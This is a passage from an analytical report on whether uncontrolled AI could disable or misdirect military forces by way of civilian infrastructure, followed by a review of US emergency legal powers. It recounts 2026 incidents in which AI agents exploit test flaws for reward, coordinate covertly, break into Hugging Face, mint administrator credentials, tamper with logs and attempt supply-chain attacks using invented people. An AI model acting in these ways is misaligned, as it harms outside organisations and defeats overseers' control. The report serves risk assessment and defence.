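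In cloud computing, software already makes important changes without human approval. In October 2025, programs wiped an Amazon database's address this way, but they were conventional automation rather than AI. The evidence for shipping is weaker still. Bailey's transport examples are road and air traffic. Maersk's terminals could not work without computers in 2017, but that does not show that AI was making decisions there.

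AI agents have caused at least one well-documented outage, inside the AI company OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training used an internal software store so heavily that it stopped working on 4 July 2026. OpenAI had rebuilt it by 8 July, and the outage did not affect the company's products. The agents only had permission to fetch software from the store, not to manage it.

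### When the operator grants the authority

An AI that runs a service could misuse its authority while trying to do its job. Suppose a utility tells an AI to keep every power line below 90 per cent of its rated load, and one line rated at 500 megawatts is carrying 500. The AI could send some of the power by another route. It could also change the line's recorded rating to 600 megawatts. The screen would then show a load of 83 per cent while the line overheated.

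OpenAI saw similar behaviour in training. It had asked an agent to recreate a software package, but the agent exploited a flaw in the test to copy the original and received a high reward. This kind of cheating became more common during one training run, and OpenAI thinks the rewards may have reinforced it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when the tools they should have used were missing or broken. An agent in a control room could face the same situation when tools break during a storm.

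But this happened in training, and a utility can limit what its AI may do. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", which means giving the AI only the permissions it needs, keeping a way to reverse its changes and having people approve the serious ones. In the example, letting only engineers change a line's rating would prevent the false reading.

Even an AI with authority to open breakers might be easy to stop. If staff can cancel its access and close the breakers themselves, the problem is a malfunction rather than a loss of control. An AI is harder to stop if it has gained access its operators do not know about. Axios reports that on 19 July one of OpenAI's models found key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to make a new administrator credential. Cancelling the earlier agents' accounts would not have been enough to keep that model out.

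### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence that an AI can break in from outside comes from the same group of agents. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers. OpenAI says a research model it never planned to release was responsible for most of this.

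Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that some agents tried to tamper with logs. He also notes that OpenAI set the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the earlier warning signs.

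The agents ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the company's public models and data. This matters to anyone who downloads them, including military contractors, because an altered model would carry the damage into their own networks.

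OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. The agents left their first message on 12 May, and an OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty let the test continue. After the outage on 4 July, the security team removed stolen credentials and rebuilt the software store, which also wiped the message board. The agents had a new board and internet access the day the rebuild finished. OpenAI began stopping the test runs only after another alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first message.

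Unlike NotPetya, these agents looked for another way in after the repair and found one within a day. They were still working on their test rather than fighting their removal, but the effect on OpenAI was much the same.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and responded faster, largely with AI of its own. The agents first ran commands on its servers on 11 July, and the company had done both by 16 July, when it told the public. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI found out it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they were no longer valid.

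The incident meets the EU code's definition of loss of control, because people had failed to direct the agents reliably. It probably doesn't meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, because OpenAI could stop the agents without ruinous cost once it understood what they were doing. It is a borderline case under the definition used here. The first repair failed, so people could not readily correct the problem, but they had not yet recognised what the problem was.

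### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July, and the tests dated back to April. The earliest breach may therefore have gone unnoticed for about three months. A harmful software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

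The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, reported an incident of its own in *Incident Report*, which covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and invented people to persuade its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

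This would have been a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust, as the SolarWinds attack did. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes similar attempts by a newer OpenAI model. With its cyber safeguards off, Astra completed such an attack without being asked in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

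OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. That could be true even if Astra has a higher attack rate, because the rates count completed attacks. A more capable model will complete more attacks even if it doesn't start more.

The table gives the times for the three cases with the clearest records.

| Where | First unauthorised act | When people noticed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
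| OpenAI's own systems | 12 May | Partly in late May and June; fully from 19 July | OpenAI stopped the test runs and isolated the main model |
| Hugging Face | By 11 July | By 16 July | Hugging Face shut the agents out |
| AISI's exercise | 25 July | 28 July | AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert |

The activity at OpenAI began during training. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and those in AISI's exercise were taking security tests with reduced safeguards, and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The incidents are good evidence that agents can enter other organisations' systems without being told to, but they are a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use.

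### Tests on simulated networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. The testers ask for these attacks, unlike those in the incidents, so the tests measure ability, not inclination. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first complete success on one of these ranges, in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for a newer version of the same model. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a tougher test from December.

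| Range | Task | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Take over a company network in 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a person | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 runs, then 6 of 10 with the newer version; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Attack an industrial control system | Mythos Preview: none, then 3 of 10 with the newer version |
| Zero Energy | Take control of the research section of a well-protected company network | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra: every completed run; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

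Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent. The first two ranges also had no defenders, and the models started with access to the network.

Zero Energy was harder because its designers had planted no route for the attacker to find and its computers had automatic protection. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 worth of computing. At that price, one attempt for each of the 200 known Volt Typhoon victims would cost $33,600. An AI running without its developer's permission would have to steal or pay for computing, but it would not need much for each target.

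The network still differed from a real one in ways that helped the models. Nobody was watching for intruders, one important Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But the network also lacked real users and forgotten old machines, which often give intruders a way in.

In September, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This may not contradict AISI's finding, because "hardened" can describe very different networks and Zero Energy had gaps in its defences. Irregular also found that Astra succeeded in only 52 per cent of its evasion tests, compared with 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An active defender might therefore have stopped some of the attacks that succeeded on AISI's network, which was unmonitored.

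### Industrial equipment and cautious utilities

An intruder who controls a company's office computers still has to operate unfamiliar equipment to cut the power. The April version of Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower simulation, but it got stuck on the ordinary computers, so the test didn't show how it would handle the industrial ones.

Booz Allen, a US consulting firm, tested AI models on real controllers, sensors and a robotic arm in an isolated laboratory resembling a factory. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models achieved all eight attack goals. In one run, a model with no engineering documents went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control network in just over 16 minutes. Volt Typhoon's hackers had collected such documents, so an AI might need less preparation than they did.

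One gateway in the laboratory had open connections to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. Anyone who took over the gateway could command all 14 devices. A base's microgrid that relies on a single controller has the same common-cause weakness.

One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a setting on the equipment prevented a remote command from starting a motor. People had to approve each physical action, so the test did not show what would have happened without that approval. The models succeeded partly by using default passwords, which a careful utility would have changed.

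Other evidence suggests that models are better at planning such attacks than at carrying them out. The security company Frenos found that three leading commercial models produced workable plans against water and power systems in about 90 per cent of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Some plans left out essential steps or assumed access the attacker did not have. Frenos said its study did not show that AI could choose targets or carry out attacks without a person directing it, a caution that works against the company's interest in selling its products.

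Outside laboratories, AI has come close to industrial systems but has not entered them. Help Net Security describes an intrusion in Mexico in which hackers used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to identify a water utility's management page as a possible way in. There was no evidence that they reached the controls. Over six months, other attacks disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days, but nobody has publicly attributed those attacks to AI.

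Utilities are also cautious about new technology, which is a good reason to doubt that many have already given AI control of their breakers. This caution makes misuse of granted authority less likely in the next few years. It offers little protection against a break-in, because an intruding AI does not need the utility's permission, and it can even help the intruder. Thapa and colleagues point out that infrastructure operators have to keep old equipment running without a break and have few chances to test changes. A utility may therefore take months to install a security update. It may also be slow to adopt defensive AI, which Hugging Face found useful.

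### Whether people could regain control in time

People stopped the agents in all three cases in the first table, which is the best reason to doubt the fourth premise. AISI needed an hour and Hugging Face a few days at most, so a base with a week of fuel could have lasted through either incident. But OpenAI and AISI owned or controlled the computers that the agents ran on. A utility under attack from an AI running elsewhere could only shut it out, as Hugging Face did. A small utility may take longer to do that than Hugging Face, which has skilled technical staff. The one in Massachusetts learned of Volt Typhoon's intrusion from the FBI after about nine months.

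The long periods before anyone noticed matter less to the fourth premise if an AI turns off the power than if it falsifies records. Everyone would notice a power cut at once, so the 68 days at OpenAI suggest how long an AI might have to prepare, not how long a base would be without electricity. Falsified records are dangerous because they can go unnoticed for a long time.

AISI thinks several of its cases could easily have ended worse. Its general security monitoring, which was not designed to cover the exercise, raised the alert three days after the first unauthorised action. A volunteer's good judgement kept the harmful code out of the software project. A utility could not count on either safeguard against a more capable model.

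Utilities can also fall back on manual operation. Suppose a utility has 30 substations and six crews, and each visit takes two hours including travel. The crews could disconnect the remote controls and close the breakers by hand at every substation in ten hours. A base with two days of fuel would then have 38 hours left.

Keeping the grid running this way is harder. Staffing every substation around the clock, with one person per eight-hour shift, would take 90 people a day, so twelve people working in pairs could not do it. They might manage if the network was stable and most substations needed no further attention, but a heat wave or a broken line would stretch them. Bailey argues that people must be able to override AI and should have clear procedures for doing so. Preparing to run while disconnected, as called for under the CI Fortify programme, is sensible even if no AI ever attacks.

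Manual operation also needs accurate information. During the Booz Allen tests, a model found that it could send commands to the controllers while making "the operator screens lie". An engineer who trusted the screen might then leave a breaker open because it appeared closed. A crew at the substation could see the breaker's true position, so telephone or radio contact with them would be more useful than another screen in the control room.

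None of these tests measured how long an AI could keep a utility's staff from restoring power. If an AI damaged large transformers, the outage could continue long after staff regained control, because replacing transformers can take years. The laboratory tests did not establish that a model could cause such damage.

### Where the two premises stand

The evidence on break-ins shows that part of the third premise is true. AI agents have entered real companies' systems without being told to, and models have operated industrial equipment in a laboratory. Nobody has publicly documented an AI doing both at a working utility, but it is plausible, particularly at a small one with weak defences. It is also plausible that an AI will misuse authority an operator has given it. However, the evidence that AI already has such authority over grids or ports is largely general claims and hypothetical examples.

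The fourth premise remains unsupported for any service that a force needs. In the incidents, people took too long to notice the problem, but no AI kept control after they had understood it and tried to stop it. The premise would be most likely to hold if the AI ran on computers that nobody could find, the utility had few trained staff, and the base had only two or three days of fuel. AISI plans to add active defenders to its ranges. If it also recorded how long the defenders took to restore each service safely, those times could be compared with a base's fuel reserve.

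## Disabling a force and redirecting it

To disable a base by cutting its power, an AI has to keep the power off until the generators run out of fuel. Changing a delivery address may require access to the records for only a minute, as long as nobody notices the change before the lorry leaves.

Suppose someone changes the brigade's port of arrival on Monday and the ship sails on Thursday. Checking the destination before the ship sails would prevent the mistake, but a later check would mean turning the ship round. Extra fuel at the base would neither prevent the mistake nor correct it.

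A person or a machine must also accept the false data. Randomly corrupted records seldom pass, because they contain impossible dates and ports that do not exist, and staff stop trusting the system. To be convincing, false data has to agree with whatever else people can see. Redirecting a force therefore takes more knowledge of how it works than disabling it does, but less time in control.

Disabling a force does not require a military aim. A shipping line's scheduling AI that had escaped its managers' control might record false delivery dates for tank parts only because late deliveries lowered its score.

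### Wrong deliveries

To misdirect supplies, an AI would have to be able to change a carrier's or a warehouse's records, as in the earlier example of swapped containers. Opening the boxes would expose the error. The nearest precedent was an accident. In 2006 the US military sent Taiwan four fuse assemblies for nuclear missiles instead of the helicopter batteries Taiwan had ordered, and the Pentagon did not realise what it had sent until March 2008, more than a year later. However, the mistake affected only one small consignment and did not change where any unit was sent.

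Larger diversions are easier to notice. To land the brigade's tanks in the wrong country, an AI would have to deceive the movement staff, the ship's captain and the soldiers waiting at the right port. An AI confined to one company's booking system could not control what all of them saw. It could more easily delay a few scarce parts, which would weaken the brigade but not redirect it.

### A logistics system inside a defence ministry

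An AI with authority over the whole supply chain would have fewer people to get past. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect uncontrolled AI, describes a hypothetical case in which a defence ministry hires a company to install an AI that allocates military supplies. The AI has access to the ministry's inventory, purchasing, transport and budget systems. It pursues efficiency targets, reroutes supplies according to its own view of the threats, and gives its overseers plausible explanations. Six months later, the force depends on its decisions. When a real disruption comes during fighting, forward positions run short of supplies.

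This system would be a military AI because a company operates it for a force in a military task. If a shipping line used the same software to schedule all its customers' cargo, that copy would be a civilian AI. It would control only one stage of the journey and could not decide which front had priority. For supplies, losing control of the military system is therefore more dangerous.

Bollinger and colleagues argue that their scenario requires only abilities that AI already has. They cite a December 2025 incident in which, by their account, an Amazon coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt a working system, causing a 13-hour outage. The incident supports their point about authority, but it is weaker evidence that an AI could mislead a ministry for six months, because an outage is easy to notice. The ministry could check for such deception by regularly comparing what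 commanders requested with what their units received, using the units' own counts.

### Altered software

To redirect a force through software, an AI would have to get a harmful change into a supplier's product before the supplier signed and distributed it. The nearest precedent is the SolarWinds attack, but those hackers used the altered update mainly to spy. An AI agent tried the first step in the UK AI Security Institute's July exercise, but the project's maintainer refused its code.

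If an altered route-planning program shows that a bridge can carry 70 tonnes when its real limit is 40, army engineers would probably inspect the bridge before a tank crossed and find the error. If the program instead marks a sound bridge as closed, the convoy takes a longer road and nobody has much reason to inspect the bridge. People are more likely to check information that could get them killed if it were wrong than a warning that only delays them. A second map from an unrelated supplier would reveal both errors, unless the two suppliers used the same bridge data.

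### Troops diverted to relief work

Failures of civilian services at home can also draw troops away from a mission. An AI could redirect troops this way without falsifying anything, but it would have to keep power, water or food distribution from working across a large area for days.

Soldiers have done such work on a large scale after natural disasters. About 50,000 National Guard members and 20,000 active-duty troops responded to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The active-duty troops were under 2 per cent of the US total. Smaller countries can have a much larger share of their forces diverted. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, Japan committed about 100,000 members of its Self-Defence Forces, more than 40 per cent of the total.

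Headcounts may understate the effect on a deployment, because relief work needs drivers, engineers, helicopters and generators, which a brigade also needs to move. Suppose an army has ten transport companies and needs eight of them to move the brigade to port in 12 days. If relief work takes four, the remaining six need 16 days. Sending four infantry battalions to fill sandbags might not delay the move.

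Whether this counts as redirecting depends on what commanders know. If they understand that an AI caused the blackout and still decide that feeding a city comes first, they have made an informed choice, though the brigade still arrives late. If they send the troops expecting a two-day repair while an uncontrolled AI keeps tripping the breakers, they have been redirected. Commanders can guard against this by asking the utility's engineers what caused the failure and whether it could happen again. Cross-checking reports of the emergency would not help, because the emergency is real. An AI could also exaggerate an emergency by falsifying damage reports, but calling a few local officials would probably expose that.

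### False evidence about who attacked

Misdirected supplies hamper an operation that commanders have already chosen, while a false belief about who attacked the country could lead its government to choose the wrong one.

An AI could create such a belief by planting evidence, but it would need to control the computers and records that investigators examine. It might also create the belief without trying to deceive anyone. Suppose an uncontrolled AI cuts power at a utility that Volt Typhoon had entered two years earlier. Investigators find authentic evidence of Chinese hackers, including stolen diagrams of the grid, and wrongly conclude that China caused the blackout.

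The nearest military precedent is from February 1998, when the United States was building up forces in the Gulf for possible strikes on Iraq. Hackers broke into US military computers, and some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. Some officials suspected Iraq. Within about a month, investigators had traced the attacks to two teenagers in California and an Israeli teenager who had guided them. The United States did not attack anyone over the intrusions. The case shows that officials can easily suspect the wrong party during a crisis, and that patient investigation can correct the mistake.

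### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential*, a RAND report by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), describes how people responded to a fictional attack of this kind. The researchers ran the same two-hour exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each run had different players, who took the roles of the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. The number of officials ranged from one of the 12 players in the third run to all 11 in the fourth.

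In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack hits driverless cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupts services across the United States, and there are reports of similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. By the second half, set a week later, investigators have confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories. Their motives are unknown, and they do not communicate.

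The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| An uncontrolled AI | Quickly lock down networks to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

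The players thought these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. They favoured more aggressive action because they were unsure whether more attacks were coming. They also identified steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening cyberdefences for infrastructure and military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

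In every run, the players wanted to shut down vulnerable equipment, but they doubted that the government knew which equipment to choose or could coordinate the shutdown with its owners. Such a shutdown could cut power to a base, as the AI's attack would.

Once players knew an AI was responsible, many thought an effective response might be almost impossible because the AI had already spread so far in the scenario. They discussed counterattacks ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. Players in one run pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications too. In two runs, players could not agree on what to ask of the public. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared they would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

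A role-played exercise can reveal what decision-makers would want to know and which of their options conflict. The conflict over China is a useful finding because it does not depend much on who was playing. The players' focus on attribution is less surprising, since the scenario withheld the attacker's identity and the first question put to them was how to respond to that uncertainty. The idea of military action against suspected states also came from the scenario, which had the government considering it.

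The exercise cannot show how likely such an attack is, or whether an AI could carry it out. Smith and colleagues say they emphasised loss of control because its consequences could be very large. They do not report how many players would have mobilised against China. Two hours of role-play also cannot show what a president would do after several days of intelligence reports and calls from allies, with real lives at risk.

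### Whether commanders' cross-checks would be enough

Commanders seldom act on a single report, which makes a force harder to redirect. They compare the report with satellite images, intercepted messages and accounts from people on the spot. This is a good safeguard against sending a ship to the wrong port, but for an attack on computer networks, its value depends on whether the sources are really separate.

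Suppose officials think China and an uncontrolled AI are equally likely to have caused a blackout. One agency then finds server records that are four times as likely to exist if China did it as if the AI did. The odds become 4 to 1, an 80 per cent chance that China is responsible. If two other agencies reach the same conclusion from separate evidence of equal strength, the odds rise to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is over 98 per cent. But if all three agencies examined the same server records, the second and third reports add nothing, and the chance is still 80 per cent. An official who did not know that the reports relied on the same records could become almost certain because of one set of records, which the AI might have altered.

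The attack on Hugging Face was a real-world test of how quickly investigators can identify an uncontrolled AI. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, it had correctly concluded that AI agents carried it out and that they appeared to be using a framework built for security research. But it did not know which model the agents used or who was behind them. It described an attacker who had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used a model without any.

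OpenAI did not recognise its own agents either. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its data, found evidence on 20 July that it was responsible, and said so publicly the next day. Outsiders would have found it hard to guess that the agents were looking for answers to a test.

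A correct public answer came only five days after disclosure, but that depended on a company investigating itself and admitting what it found. The victim, Hugging Face, also had difficulty with its own investigation because commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack records. Their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to run a freely available model on its own computers instead, and that model helped it work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

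Other victims have waited longer for an explanation. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, a Russian-language summary of an Associated Press report, says that an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health statistics portal without permission in June 2026, but the company did not tell the government until 10 September. The research group Transluce also found uncontrolled AI activity on US government websites, some of which it could not clearly trace to OpenAI. Missing records can make tracing harder, and Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* reports that a digital forensics firm found that agents had erased traces of their activity, though it could not tell whether they did so to avoid detection.

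These incidents did little damage, and no government had reason to consider a military response. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, the US agencies involved report no sign of harm. After 26 deaths, investigators would have far more staff and legal authority, but leaders would be under pressure to act before the investigation finished.

Governments could lose some of that time working out what kind of event they faced. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The fictional crisis involved criminals misusing an AI model, not a loss of control. Without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also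 had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks. A government trying to identify an uncontrolled AI could have the same problem, since the developer may hold the best evidence and have good reason to delay releasing it.

Cross-checking would therefore probably prevent a deliberate strike on the wrong country, if leaders waited for evidence from outside the compromised networks. It is less likely to prevent a precautionary deployment in the first few days. If the Pentagon kept the brigade's ships out of the Atlantic because it expected a war with China, it would have redirected the brigade on a false belief, even if no fighting followed. Some forces might move towards the Pacific even without that belief, because the RAND players also worried that China or another state would exploit the crisis, whoever had caused it.

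Players in all four runs wanted international cooperation against the AI, including with China, and saw value in setting up a private channel to Beijing beforehand. A denial alone over that channel would be weak evidence, since China also denies the Volt Typhoon intrusions. Washington would have better reason to believe Beijing if China shared records of the same attack on its own networks and shut down the Chinese computers that the AI was using.

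## Legal powers over civilian infrastructure in an emergency

A government that loses a civilian service can order a power company to run a plant, a factory to fill a military order first, or an airline to supply aircraft, rather than wait for the owner to restore the service. If such orders worked against an AI that had taken over a utility, the fourth premise, that people could not regain control in time, would be much weaker. But Congress wrote most of the US laws that allow such orders between 1934 and 1950, to deal with shortages and unwilling companies.

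### The main American powers

| Power | Who can use it | Trigger | What it compels | How long it lasts | Latest known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Energy secretary | War, or an emergency from a power shortage or "other causes" | Power companies must generate, deliver or connect | 90 days at a time if the order conflicts with environmental rules; otherwise no fixed limit | November 2026 |
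| Federal Power Act, section 215A | Energy secretary, after a written finding by the president | Malicious electronic act, electromagnetic pulse, solar storm or physical attack | Owners, operators and users of important grid equipment must take emergency measures | 15 days, renewable with a new finding | None |
| Defense Production Act, priority orders | President, through federal departments | A need of national defence, including the repair of critical infrastructure | Companies must accept certain orders and fill them first | Until the supplier fills the order | Routine |
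| Communications Act, section 706 | President | War or threat of war; for radio, any national emergency | Networks must close or accept government control | For wire networks, up to six months after the threat ends | Second World War |
| Civil Reserve Air Fleet | Head of TRANSCOM, with the defence secretary's approval | Three stages, from a regional crisis to national mobilisation | Airlines must supply the aircraft they have pledged | Until the Pentagon ends the activation | August 2021 |
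| Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement | Head of TRANSCOM, with the defence secretary's approval | Three stages, as for aircraft | Shipping lines must supply the ships they have pledged | Until the Pentagon ends the activation | None |

Section 202(c) lets the Energy Department order almost any temporary change to how the electricity system runs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026). The department used it for 39 events between 2000 and 1 October 2026, 23 of them storms, heat waves or other weather. The shortest order ran for four hours on each of two days, and the longest series lasted from June 2017 to March 2019.

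These orders have mostly dealt with producing power rather than who receives it. Those issued between 2000 and 2024 either kept particular power stations running or connected the Texas grid to its neighbours. The department issued one for the Texas winter storm of February 2021, but 12 of the state's 15 military installations lost power for several days, according to *Electricity demand is rising*, an Atlantic Council article by Dockery, Rickerson and Bazilian (2026).

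In September 2026 a federal appeals court limited section 202(c) to risks that need an immediate response from the Energy Department. The department could almost certainly still use it during a blackout caused by an AI, but probably could not use it to make utilities permanently serve military bases first, because that would be a matter of planning.

Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in 2015 to deal with attacks and solar storms. Before it can be used, the president must identify a "grid security emergency" in writing, and there is no public record of any president doing so. The section may not cover emergencies caused by AI. Lawyers could argue about whether an AI that breaks into a utility to find the answers to a test has committed a "malicious act". If a utility's own AI blacked out a city by mistake, there would be no malicious act, and the energy secretary would have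 to use section 202(c) instead.

The Defense Production Act works through purchases. An official attaches a priority rating to a contract, and the supplier must fill it before its other orders. The Pentagon routinely does this for weapons and parts. In January 2001, Presidents Clinton and Bush used the act to keep natural gas flowing to a California utility whose suppliers feared it could not pay. Another part of the act lets the government pay to expand production. President Trump invoked that part for grid equipment in April 2026, according to the construction magazine ENR. New production capacity would come too late, however, for a base already running on diesel generators.

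Once the players in RAND's exercise knew an AI was spreading, they wanted a power to shut down networks. Section 706 of the Communications Act comes closest to providing one. It lets the president close radio stations in any proclaimed national emergency, but wire networks only in a war or under threat of war. Cables carry most internet traffic, so the stricter test would probably apply, and an AI that no state had sent might not count as a war or a threat of war. It is also unclear whether the section covers data centres.

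The Pentagon relies mainly on advance agreements with companies for aircraft, as it does for ships. In August 2021 it called up 18 airliners to carry people evacuated from Afghanistan. The airliners flew from transit points outside the country, so the military still had to get people out of Kabul.

### Defense critical electric infrastructure

Section 215A also created a category called defense critical electric infrastructure, meant for the grid's military customers. The energy secretary designates facilities that are critical to national defence and vulnerable to losing outside power, and the category covers any electrical equipment that serves such a facility but belongs to someone else.

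The defence category matters most for small suppliers. The law's general category, critical electric infrastructure, covers only the bulk-power system, so it would leave out a local utility like the one Volt Typhoon entered in Massachusetts. The defence category could include such a utility if it served a designated facility.

But the designation applies only in the 48 contiguous states and Washington, DC, so it leaves out Guam, Hawaii and Alaska. The Department of Energy has had to use the older power for Guam. Its *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists an August order that directed the island's power authority to run specified generators for about three months.

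Dockery and his co-authors complain that the government has hardly used the designation. The Energy Department and the Pentagon chose the critical facilities in 2019 and in 2020 signed an agreement to work together, but the article says they have yet to put it into practice. It adds that the designation keeps information about important lines secret but does not require utilities to repair those lines before others.

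Official records support much of this, at least for the early years. Congress wanted procedures for emergency orders within 180 days of December 2015, but the Department of Energy's rule did not take effect until January 2018, about 19 months late (Department of Energy, 2018). *Defense Critical Electric Infrastructure* (DeCesaro and Zetterberg, 2020) presented the department's plans for the programme's first year in October 2020. The budget request was $1.65 million, about 2 per cent of the cost of the backup-power project at Fort Bragg.

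Vasquez (2022), in *DOE, Pentagon misaligned on military grid defense program*, described a report for the department based on interviews with utility officials. The officials said the government had done little to follow up since notifying them in 2019, and they did not know which department was in charge. They also objected to charging ordinary customers for military needs. But the report found that the department's coordination with the industry had improved.

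The evidence for more recent years is thinner. *Powering the Fight* (Emanuel, Rogers and Rickerson, 2026) makes the same criticism as the Atlantic Council article, but Rickerson co-wrote both and runs a consulting firm that works on energy for defence. The department's list of 2026 orders cannot confirm or refute the criticism because it covers only section 202(c).

The designation does not itself give a base priority, but the energy secretary could order a utility to restore the base first in a grid security emergency. DeCesaro and Zetterberg listed faster restoration for these facilities among the uses of emergency orders. The facility's owner would have to pay the full extra cost. This gap in priority is therefore widest after a hurricane or an accident, because neither is a grid security emergency.

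Dockery and colleagues say that no federal or state rule puts bases ahead of ordinary customers, but their account of California includes a partial exception. Since 1980, utilities there have exempted agencies essential to national defence from rotating power cuts, though the exemption does not cover repairs after a storm. In Virginia, the utility serving the Norfolk naval station gives first priority to hospitals, police and fire stations and water treatment plants, and does not mention defence. Telephone companies, by contrast, must repair lines enrolled in a federal priority scheme before others.

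AI data centres may soon compete with military bases for designation as critical defence facilities. In *Executive Order 14299* (2025), President Trump told the energy secretary to start designating those at or linked to Department of Energy sites, where appropriate. If an uncontrolled AI were running in one of these data centres, officials would need to keep the power off there, whatever the site's priority for power.

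### The threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic

In February 2026, during the dispute over Claude's military use, Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its services without restrictions. The government ordinarily uses the act to decide which customer a supplier serves first, but Hegseth wanted to use it to change what Anthropic sold and on what terms.

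Under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, a company may reject an order if the buyer will not meet the company's usual terms of sale or if the company does not supply the item, unless the department directs otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that its ban on two uses was a term of sale, and that a Claude retrained to refuse nothing was a product it did not make. The government could have replied that Claude Gov already existed and that it only wanted the restrictions lifted. The government would have had a stronger case for making Anthropic deliver the existing model than for making it train a new one.

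No court had to decide, because Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk instead. The two threats were also hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was too risky to buy and the other that it was too important to do without.

### Britain and Germany

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives the British government broad emergency powers. If an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and existing law may not be enough, the government can make regulations with the force of an act of Parliament, including regulations to requisition property. These lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. A regional blackout caused by an AI would qualify whether or not the AI intended harm. But the powers are largely untested, since ministers did not use them even in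 the covid-19 pandemic.

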